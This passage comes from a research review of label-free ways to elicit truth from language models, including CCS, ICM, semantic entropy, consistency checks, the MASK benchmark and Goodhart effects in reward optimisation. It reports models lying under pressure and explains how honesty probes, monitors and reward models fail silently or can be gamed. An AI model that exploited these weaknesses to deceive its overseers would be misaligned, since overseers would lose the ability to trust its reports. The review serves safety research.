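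On Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on film reviews with random words from 53% to 77%. It raised the PCA variant from 51% to 81%, while a probe fitted with labels reached 94%. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA rose only from 68% to 69%. Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem milder than Farquhar and colleagues had. Few of their Mistral probes predicted Alice's opinion, and they could not reproduce the experiment about Alice's dislike of capitalism on any of three models.

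Cluster normalisation did not make CCS less sensitive to the prompt. On a set of common claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, it scored 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues argue that the prompt changes whose knowledge the model simulates, so there is no distraction to remove in this case. A labelled probe scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was available under the plain prompt too, but CCS was worse at finding it.

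Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalisation on maths problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, and found no appreciable improvement. Perhaps this is because the professor names a different number in each problem, so the prompts where he backs the first solution don't form a neat group the way the "Banana" prompts do.

### Labels that predict one another

ICM starts with a list of unlabelled claims and a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It looks for the assignment of "True" and "False" to the claims that gets the highest score. The main part of the score is mutual predictability:

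mutual predictability = Σᵢ log P(label i | claim i, all the other claims with their labels)

To compute one term, Wen and colleagues hide one claim's label, show the model all the other labelled claims, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Marking the claims that favour honesty and correct code as true gives a high score, because the model can predict each label from the others. Reversing all four labels would be equally consistent. ICM can tell the two assignments apart, which CCS could not, because the labels are meaningful words to the model and it assigns the reversed set a lower probability.

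To discourage giving every claim the same label, the full score subtracts contradictions:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Calling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true is a contradiction, as is accepting two different answers to one maths problem. The penalty for contradictions can be too small to rule out labelling everything "True". Suppose the model predicts each of 100 sensible labels with probability 0.9, which gives a mutual predictability of −10.5. If labelling everything "True" raised each probability to 0.99, the figure would be −1.0. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the uniform labelling would gain about 477 points. If the claims form 50 contradictory pairs, the penalty is only 100 points, even when the sum counts each pair in both directions. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so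 their search also repairs them directly.

The search begins with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step it picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels. If the new label contradicts another, the search tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best-scoring one. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it still accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T decreases over time. With the published settings, a fall of 5 points has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some falls lets the search correct poor early labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

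The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that learned from different sets of labels. The reference labels are the true answers, except for the assistant responses, where each label is one human annotator's choice.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
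| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Comparing assistant responses | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

For the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, Wen and colleagues used a faster version that splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it relabel the part left out. They used this version to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained the assistant against that reward model for 250,000 episodes. The resulting assistant scored higher on chat and safety than one trained on human labels, but lower on maths and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which rated the two assistants' answers about equally, but this does not show that the answers were equally honest.

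With 5,000 pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels produced a more accurate reward model on average than ICM labels did. On the two hardest test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. ICM draws out what a model already knows, so it can't be expected to match good human labels on tasks that require knowledge the model lacks.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve. ICM had to pick the better of two poems, and they counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the question pointed to that preference. This limit is fair because a human judge with the same instructions would also fail. A failure would be more worrying if the prompt plainly asked for the truth.

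### Coherent, but whose view?

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features satisfy the rules of logic. It excludes some of those features, because labels based on an arbitrary feature may be consistent but hard to predict from one another. But labels based on a political outlook are also predictable from one another. Someone who knows a voter's views on gun control and taxes can often guess their view on abortion.

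*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups. On survey questions put to Democrats, Republicans and Independents, examples with ICM labels led to 81.9% accuracy in predicting a group's majority answer, compared with 81.0% for examples with the real answers. On surveys from different countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. ICM significantly improved results for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, and results for Brazil got worse.

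That result achieves what Mahbub and colleagues wanted, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to read ICM's labels as the model's own beliefs, because the labels depend on which point of view the prompt calls up. Farquhar and colleagues' evidence about other points of view came from a character described in a prompt. Here, the same procedure that recovers correct maths solutions also recovers the opinions of real groups, with no description beyond the group's name.

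Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They study the joint probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, which is closely related to mutual predictability. They prove that, when some true labels are available, favouring answers with high joint probability maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the right answers, which is an argument for using a pretrained model. They caution that a better lower bound does not make a method the best in practice, and the case with no labels at all rests on a conjecture. The theory gives little reason to trust these methods where a misconception is widespread, because the pretrained model will then give high probability to the wrong answers.

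Qiu and colleagues' experiment on deception is more encouraging. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and also solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a far weaker model, then scored both. When it scored each solution separately, it assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions to related problems supported one another. This suggests that a weak judge can detect some deception that it can't follow, although the experiment was preliminary and GPT-5 wasn't trying to beat this score.

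### How hard were the benchmarks?

ICM's results look less remarkable beside those of much simpler methods. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the same datasets without calculating mutual predictability directly. On the task of comparing assistant responses, a model that saw one example with a random label came within a percentage point of a model that saw correctly labelled examples. On that task and the maths task, taking the model's first guesses, removing contradictions and fine-tuning on the result was nearly enough. Closing most of the gap to performance with a few thousand true labels was therefore "not a very high bar" on these datasets.

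Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that some of the 90.9% may come from leaked labels. The consistency rule there used information about which answers to a question shared the same true label. If a question had five false answers and one was absurd enough for the model to label it false, the rule could force that correct label onto the other four.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On the assistant responses, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the blogs, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Qiu and colleagues saw a comparable decline when they ran their own search on school maths with a small Llama model. Accuracy began at 25% and ended at 36% after 40 rounds, but the peaks of the individual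 runs averaged 46%. Taking the best round of each run exaggerates the fall. Stopping near the peak would still clearly have helped, but finding the peak requires labels.

More data did not close the gap either. With over ten times as many examples, training on true labels gained about 10 points. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at that size because the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

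### Three harder tests

All of these datasets have roughly balanced answers, no feature more prominent than truth, and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with the 8-billion-parameter version for most tests, the 70-billion-parameter version for questions without a right answer, and both for detecting malicious commands. The models judged each claim without writing out any reasoning.

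The label-free methods were CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting. ICM was left out because of its cost, and bootstrapped prompting took its place. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some claims, sees its own labels as examples, and labels the claims again. Earlier work had found these labels about as accurate as ICM's, so the results are indirect evidence about ICM.

They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a model or probe on true labels from an easy task in the hope that what it learns will carry over to a hard one. For the easy task, they fitted a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. As in the original CCS study, they used the answer key to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true".

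**Prominent features.** Each maths prompt in the first test offered two solutions, one of them right. Canavan and colleagues added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The size of the drop seems to depend on how much the model attends to a feature, and an expert's endorsement affects the model more than grammar does.

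Similar problems appeared with natural data. LIAR is a collection of political statements with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Most methods sorted these statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct. A small model may not know whether many of the statements are true, which would make political leaning easier to find, but a user would still receive political labels presented as truth labels. On comments from news sites, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

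**Imbalanced training sets.** The second test varied the share of correct solutions in the maths training set from 0% to 100%. Normalisation should remove truth from the activations when the solutions are all correct or all wrong. CCS and PCA got significantly worse when all the solutions were correct, but when all were wrong they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as much more wrong than others, so enough variation remains after normalisation subtracts the average, while it represents correct solutions more alike.

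The more realistic version used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them reached an AUROC above 0.75. The number-comparison probe, which does not use the training set, reached 0.87 on the larger Llama but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The label-free methods were already weak on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues' post on the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes this to prominent features such as answer length.

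**Questions without a right answer.** The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the variance in scores that came from variation among the maths scores. The share is 100% if the value judgements all get the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores are distributed alike. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

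The methods went wrong in different ways. CCS largely learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, which is a coherent way to label the data but has nothing to do with whether the claims can be true. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and it probably made the CCS error more likely than it would be in practice.

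### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues hoped that truth might be among the few most prominent features, even if it was not the first. They combined up to 256 directions, either random ones or the leading PCA components. One version flipped each probe if needed so that it agreed with the others on most examples. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number comparisons. They also fitted single probes jointly to the CCS loss on the hard task and to the easy labels.

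These combinations helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA components were the only methods that tracked truth more closely than political leaning on LIAR, but they failed on the news comments, and no combination was reliable across the three tests. Agreement between probes is a weak safeguard when most of them respond to the same prominent feature, because the vote then reflects that feature.

Labels on easy questions can at least direct a probe towards truth, but researchers disagree about how well such training generalises to harder questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, cite earlier work in which training on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. They then sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of models, and fine-tuned models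 on one level at a time. Improvements generalised best to neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse. They also found little relation between what people and models find difficult, so a task that people can label easily may be hard for the model. Their experiments fine-tuned whole models, so the results may differ for a probe, which leaves the model unchanged.

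### Failures nobody can measure

Canavan and colleagues could report all these failures because they had the right answers, which a user who needs a label-free method lacks. Suppose a company uses such a method to search its AI agents' records for crimes that people would overlook. If the method sorts the records by length instead of legality, it may classify nearly all of them as legal, and the results would look much the same if the agents were honest. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure and warn that it could go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

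A high score on the method's own measure doesn't show that its labels are based on truth, because labels based on political leaning may predict one another just as well. Good results on school maths aren't enough evidence either, because the methods that failed on LIAR had done well there. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that share the difficulties of the intended use. Such tests can expose a bad method, but the real task may contain a distraction that nobody thought to include in them.

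Their tests also leave out models that actively interfere with the method, as they note. The professor's endorsement and the political slant were properties of the data, and the Llama models were not rewarded in training for misleading a probe. The other experiments with cluster normalisation and ICM also did not use a model trained to defeat the method. The nearest case is the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, which was rewarded for answers that an ICM-based reward model scored highly. Wen and colleagues compared the quality of its answers with that of its counterpart's, but did not measure how accurate the reward model remained during that training.

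## What does agreement among a model's own answers reveal?

Anyone who can use a model can ask it the same question ten times and compare the answers, without access to its activations. If it gives the same date for a battle every time, it probably isn't guessing, but if it gives ten different dates, at least nine are wrong. Self-consistency samples many answers and keeps the most common one, and the share of samples that agree with it is a measure of confidence. Agreement can also be used as a training reward, though Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such rewards are vulnerable to correlated errors.

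A language model's answers to the same question can vary because it gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so agreement among repeated answers is informative only at temperatures above zero.

### Entropy over meanings

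Counting answers is easy when they are numbers. It is harder with sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. The spread over the groups is then

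semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The standard version estimates p(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group and works about as well.

If ten answers, grouped by meaning, form groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. A split of six and four gives 0.67, even though the largest group still has six answers. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 whether they are right or wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

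Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on chance. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib acts on, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that counted every wording as a different answer. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as two meanings and made a sound answer look like a guess.

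*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that resampling will expose many errors. In nine models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers occurred when the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2. If each sample has a 20% chance of being right, ten samples will all be wrong only 11% of the time.

Catching guesses has some bearing on honesty because a model that states a guess as fact misrepresents how sure it is. But Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch misconceptions learned from the training data or lies told in pursuit of a reward. If a model learned to tell every customer that a faulty product is safe, those answers would have a semantic entropy of zero.

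### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters repeat a mistake on science and trivia questions. They call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the errors that remained.

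Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures follow almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, which also needs no labels, did better in seven of eight comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75.

Tan and colleagues leave the cause of these errors open. A misconception common in training data should mislead most models, yet when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Many of the errors therefore seem specific to one model. The overlap may be low partly because the Llama model is five times larger and knows more, so two equally capable models might share more of their errors.

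Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 0.95. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions (1,366 versus 97 for Mistral-7B). They also gave more correct answers confidently, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. By Huang and colleagues' counts, that share rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones.

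When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that had produced these confident errors, the tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Li, Dai and Li (2026) found in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* that only about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's errors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, were identical across ten samples. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues counted all errors, while Huang and colleagues counted only confident ones.

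Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. The 0.51 can't be typical of tuned models, because the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported came from chat and instruction-tuned models, and Li and colleagues measured between 0.66 and 0.78 on three other tuned models. Perhaps the 0.51 mostly reflects confident errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

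The direction of the effect is still plausible. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models more confident and their outputs steadily more alike, mainly by concentrating probability on responses that earned high rewards. Semantic entropy depends on variation among a model's answers, so training that reduces this variation can make it less accurate even if nobody rewards agreement.

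Training can also restore some of the variation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several paraphrases of each correct answer and trained them to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The models' wording became more varied on all questions, but the meaning of their answers became more varied mainly when they were wrong. On SQuAD, the AUROC for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.705 to as much as 0.759, compared with 0.720 after ordinary fine-tuning. This training used correct answers, so it does not show that a developer could repair the signal without labels.

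### Answers to related questions

A model that gives the same answer every time may still contradict itself on a related question. For example, it might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a general test for such contradictions. The test uses inputs whose correct answers must satisfy some rule and checks whether the model's answers satisfy it too. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one, and answers that pass may all be wrong.

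Even a model that outperforms people can give inconsistent answers. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. But doing so changed the superhuman engine Leela Chess Zero's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in about 0.1% of 200,000 such positions. Language models were much less consistent at forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions. GPT-4 also strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities, on 58.8%.

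Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the idea to ten rules and a common unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When two forecasts should add up to 1, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1 in total, but they score 0.057 because errors near 0 and 1 cost more in this kind of betting.

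These scores help predict accuracy, but some rules predict it much better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared the scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The best predictor was the rule that the chance of reaching a final, times the chance of winning it once there, must equal the chance of doing both. Across models, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of models was small, and some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

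Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit under one or two rules. The forecasts then obeyed those rules better, but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on the other rules. In an earlier study, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but inconsistency between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

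A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and paraphrases. It fails the rule about finals, since half of a half is a quarter, so a varied set of checks is harder to satisfy with empty answers. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might also expose lies, assuming the truth is easier to keep consistent. That seems likely for a lie with many consequences to keep consistent, but much less likely for an isolated lie.

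### Changing the incentive

The MASK benchmark compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers, so it can detect a lie that the model repeats every time, as long as the model lies only under pressure. A neutral question might ask whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, and a pressure prompt might ask for a speech by a politician who needs it to be lower. Another language model records which answer, if any, each response gives, and a program compares the two. The results agreed with hand labelling 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, all from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of the prompts, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%.

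Scoring honesty this way needs no answer key, unlike scoring accuracy. But the designers relied on known facts to write the pressure prompts, because each one has to push the model towards a falsehood. The method would therefore be harder to apply to questions that nobody can answer than the scoring rule suggests.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief count as honest. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore adds a normalised score that excludes cases where it cannot determine what the model knows.

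Neither version of the honesty score protects against a change in the neutral answers. Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 prompts, so its honesty score is 60%. If it began to contradict itself under neutral questioning on 30 of those 40, the benchmark would record no belief for those 30 and stop counting them as lies. The score would rise to 90%, and the normalised score to 86% (60 out of 70). If the model instead gave the same false answer on those 30 in the neutral condition as under pressure, both scores would be 90%. In either case, its statements under pressure would be as false as before. The accuracy score would reveal the change, but only because it uses an answer key. An experiment that uses MASK to judge whether training on a probe has made a model more honest could mistake a change in the neutral answers for an increase in honesty.

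The "no belief" rule also complicates comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the belief checks more often, so more of their answers could be scored as lies. This may partly explain why honesty falls as training compute increases.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questions whether the conflicts that MASK finds are lies. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in its reply, but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a short story would. Smith and colleagues also asked several models how plausible the prompts were, and most of the models rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users.

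A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" is sincere in that conversation, even though it conflicts with the neutral answer. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that present new evidence.

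To support the benchmark, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o after each response whether it had lied, in a way meant to release it from its role. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could distinguish what it said from what it believed, but weaker evidence that it intended to deceive, because an actor would also admit afterwards that the lines were untrue.

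### Outputs compared with probes

The average probability of an answer's tokens can detect wrong answers better than a probe on the model's activations, even though activations may hold information that never reaches the output. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. The probes were fitted with labels, which token probability doesn't need. Token probability was the better detector in all but the two smallest models. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.752, against 0.671 for the probe. Token probability is computed from a single answer, so it measures confidence rather than agreement between samples.

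Other comparisons give a more mixed picture. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, and all the probes in it used labels.

| Study | Errors to detect | Output signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | All errors, average over 30 combinations | Semantic entropy, 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Roy and colleagues | All errors, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA | Token probability, 0.75 | 0.67 |
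| Tan and colleagues | Varying errors, Llama 3.1-8B on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Tan and colleagues | Self-consistent errors, same model and questions | Semantic entropy, 0.52 | 0.79 |

The studies differ in the probes they used as well as the errors they examined. Tan and colleagues used a small neural network, while the other two studies used linear probes, fitted on only a few hundred questions per dataset. Roy and colleagues' probes also used only the first few tokens of the answer. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what a well-trained probe could do, or to models much larger than 7 billion parameters. The last row matters most for choosing between the signals, because it covers the errors that resampling cannot find. Tan and colleagues' probes did worse when trained on one question set and tested on another, but their AUROCs on self-consistent errors were still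 between 0.69 and 0.79.

Another advantage of probes is that they can flag a question before the model has written anything. Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by shifting the activations along the probe's direction, but no wrong answer became right in any of the seven models. Levinstein and Herrmann's second condition calls for this kind of test, and the failure may mean that the models do not use the information the probe detects. But Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one position, and a shift towards "true" probably could not supply a fact that the model had never learned.

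None of these comparisons included a label-free probe. CCS has generally been less accurate than labelled probes on the same activations, so it would probably have trailed token probability by more than they did. It is less clear whether CCS would keep any of the labelled probes' advantage on self-consistent errors. Those probes may have learned to detect obscure questions that the model tends to get wrong, and CCS could not learn that from the difference between a "yes" and a "no" to the same question.

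## Why would optimising a signal make it less informative?

The tests described so far measured each signal on answers that a model happened to give. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common. Some of these score highly because they are true, and others because errors in the signal make their scores too high.

### Selecting errors along with the truth

Suppose a signal's score U is truthfulness V plus an error E, where V and E are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected truthfulness of an answer is then

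expected V given U = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where var stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 has an expected truthfulness of 1.

Searching over more answers widens the gap between score and truthfulness. With both variances at 1, the best of 10 answers has an average score of about 2.2 and an expected truthfulness of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, these rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The score also becomes less useful for comparing answers. Its correlation with truthfulness is 0.71 among ordinary answers, but only about 0.33 among the winners of many best-of-1,000 searches, because the winners have similar scores while their errors still differ.

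In this model, optimising a signal always increases truthfulness, though more slowly than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues, who derive the formula in their study of reward models, point out that it can't explain the fall in quality they observed.

### Goodhart's law

The fall is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

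Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest form to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. But that calculation requires an estimate of the error's variance, which normally comes from labels.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike any in which people have checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. Similarly, a probe that works on short factual answers may fail on the long technical arguments that training favours. *Embedded Agency* says that this kind of failure often comes with little or no warning.

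Causal Goodhart results from acting on the measure, or on something linked to it, instead of on the goal. For example, a teacher can raise the grades in the register by editing them, without students learning any more. Similarly, training could shift a language model's activations along a probe's direction without making its statements any less false.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly untrue) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Rewarding a model for a high honesty score can have a similar result, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned against extrapolating their results to models that can.

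### When a few errors are enormous

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same question for training with a KL penalty.

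The penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that, under the reference model, scores exceed x with probability 1/x², so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If instead one in 10,000 of the policy's answers scores above 100,000, the average rises as much and the divergence is only about 0.001 nats. In both cases, at least 99% of the answers are exactly as truthful as before. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, answers above 1,000 would be so rare that giving one 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

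Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an average score as high as you like while diverging as little as you like from the original policy. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, that policy may be no more truthful than the original. They find that heavy-tailed errors cause a similar problem when you keep only outputs that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected truthfulness eventually returns to its ordinary average, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of truthfulness, expected truthfulness rises without limit, provided that truthfulness has no upper limit.

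These proofs show that bad policies exist but don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely both grow, which might still produce good results. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Their measurements of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

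A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure, and most honesty signals have such a limit. A probe's probability can't exceed 1, and neither can the share of samples that agree. The danger is greater for scores with no upper limit, such as a probe's raw output before it is converted to a probability. The limit has to apply to each answer, because capping only the average still allows rare, enormous scores.

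### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in 2022 by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised GPT-3-type policies against those, and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the results fitted two curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

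reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality under best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5 (choosing from about 1,400 answers) and return to its starting level at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the eventual fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early.

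*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of training data, which Aouad and colleagues later supplied. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

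√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further divergence risks overoptimisation. Extra labels help slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. In experiments across that range, the best achievable quality followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

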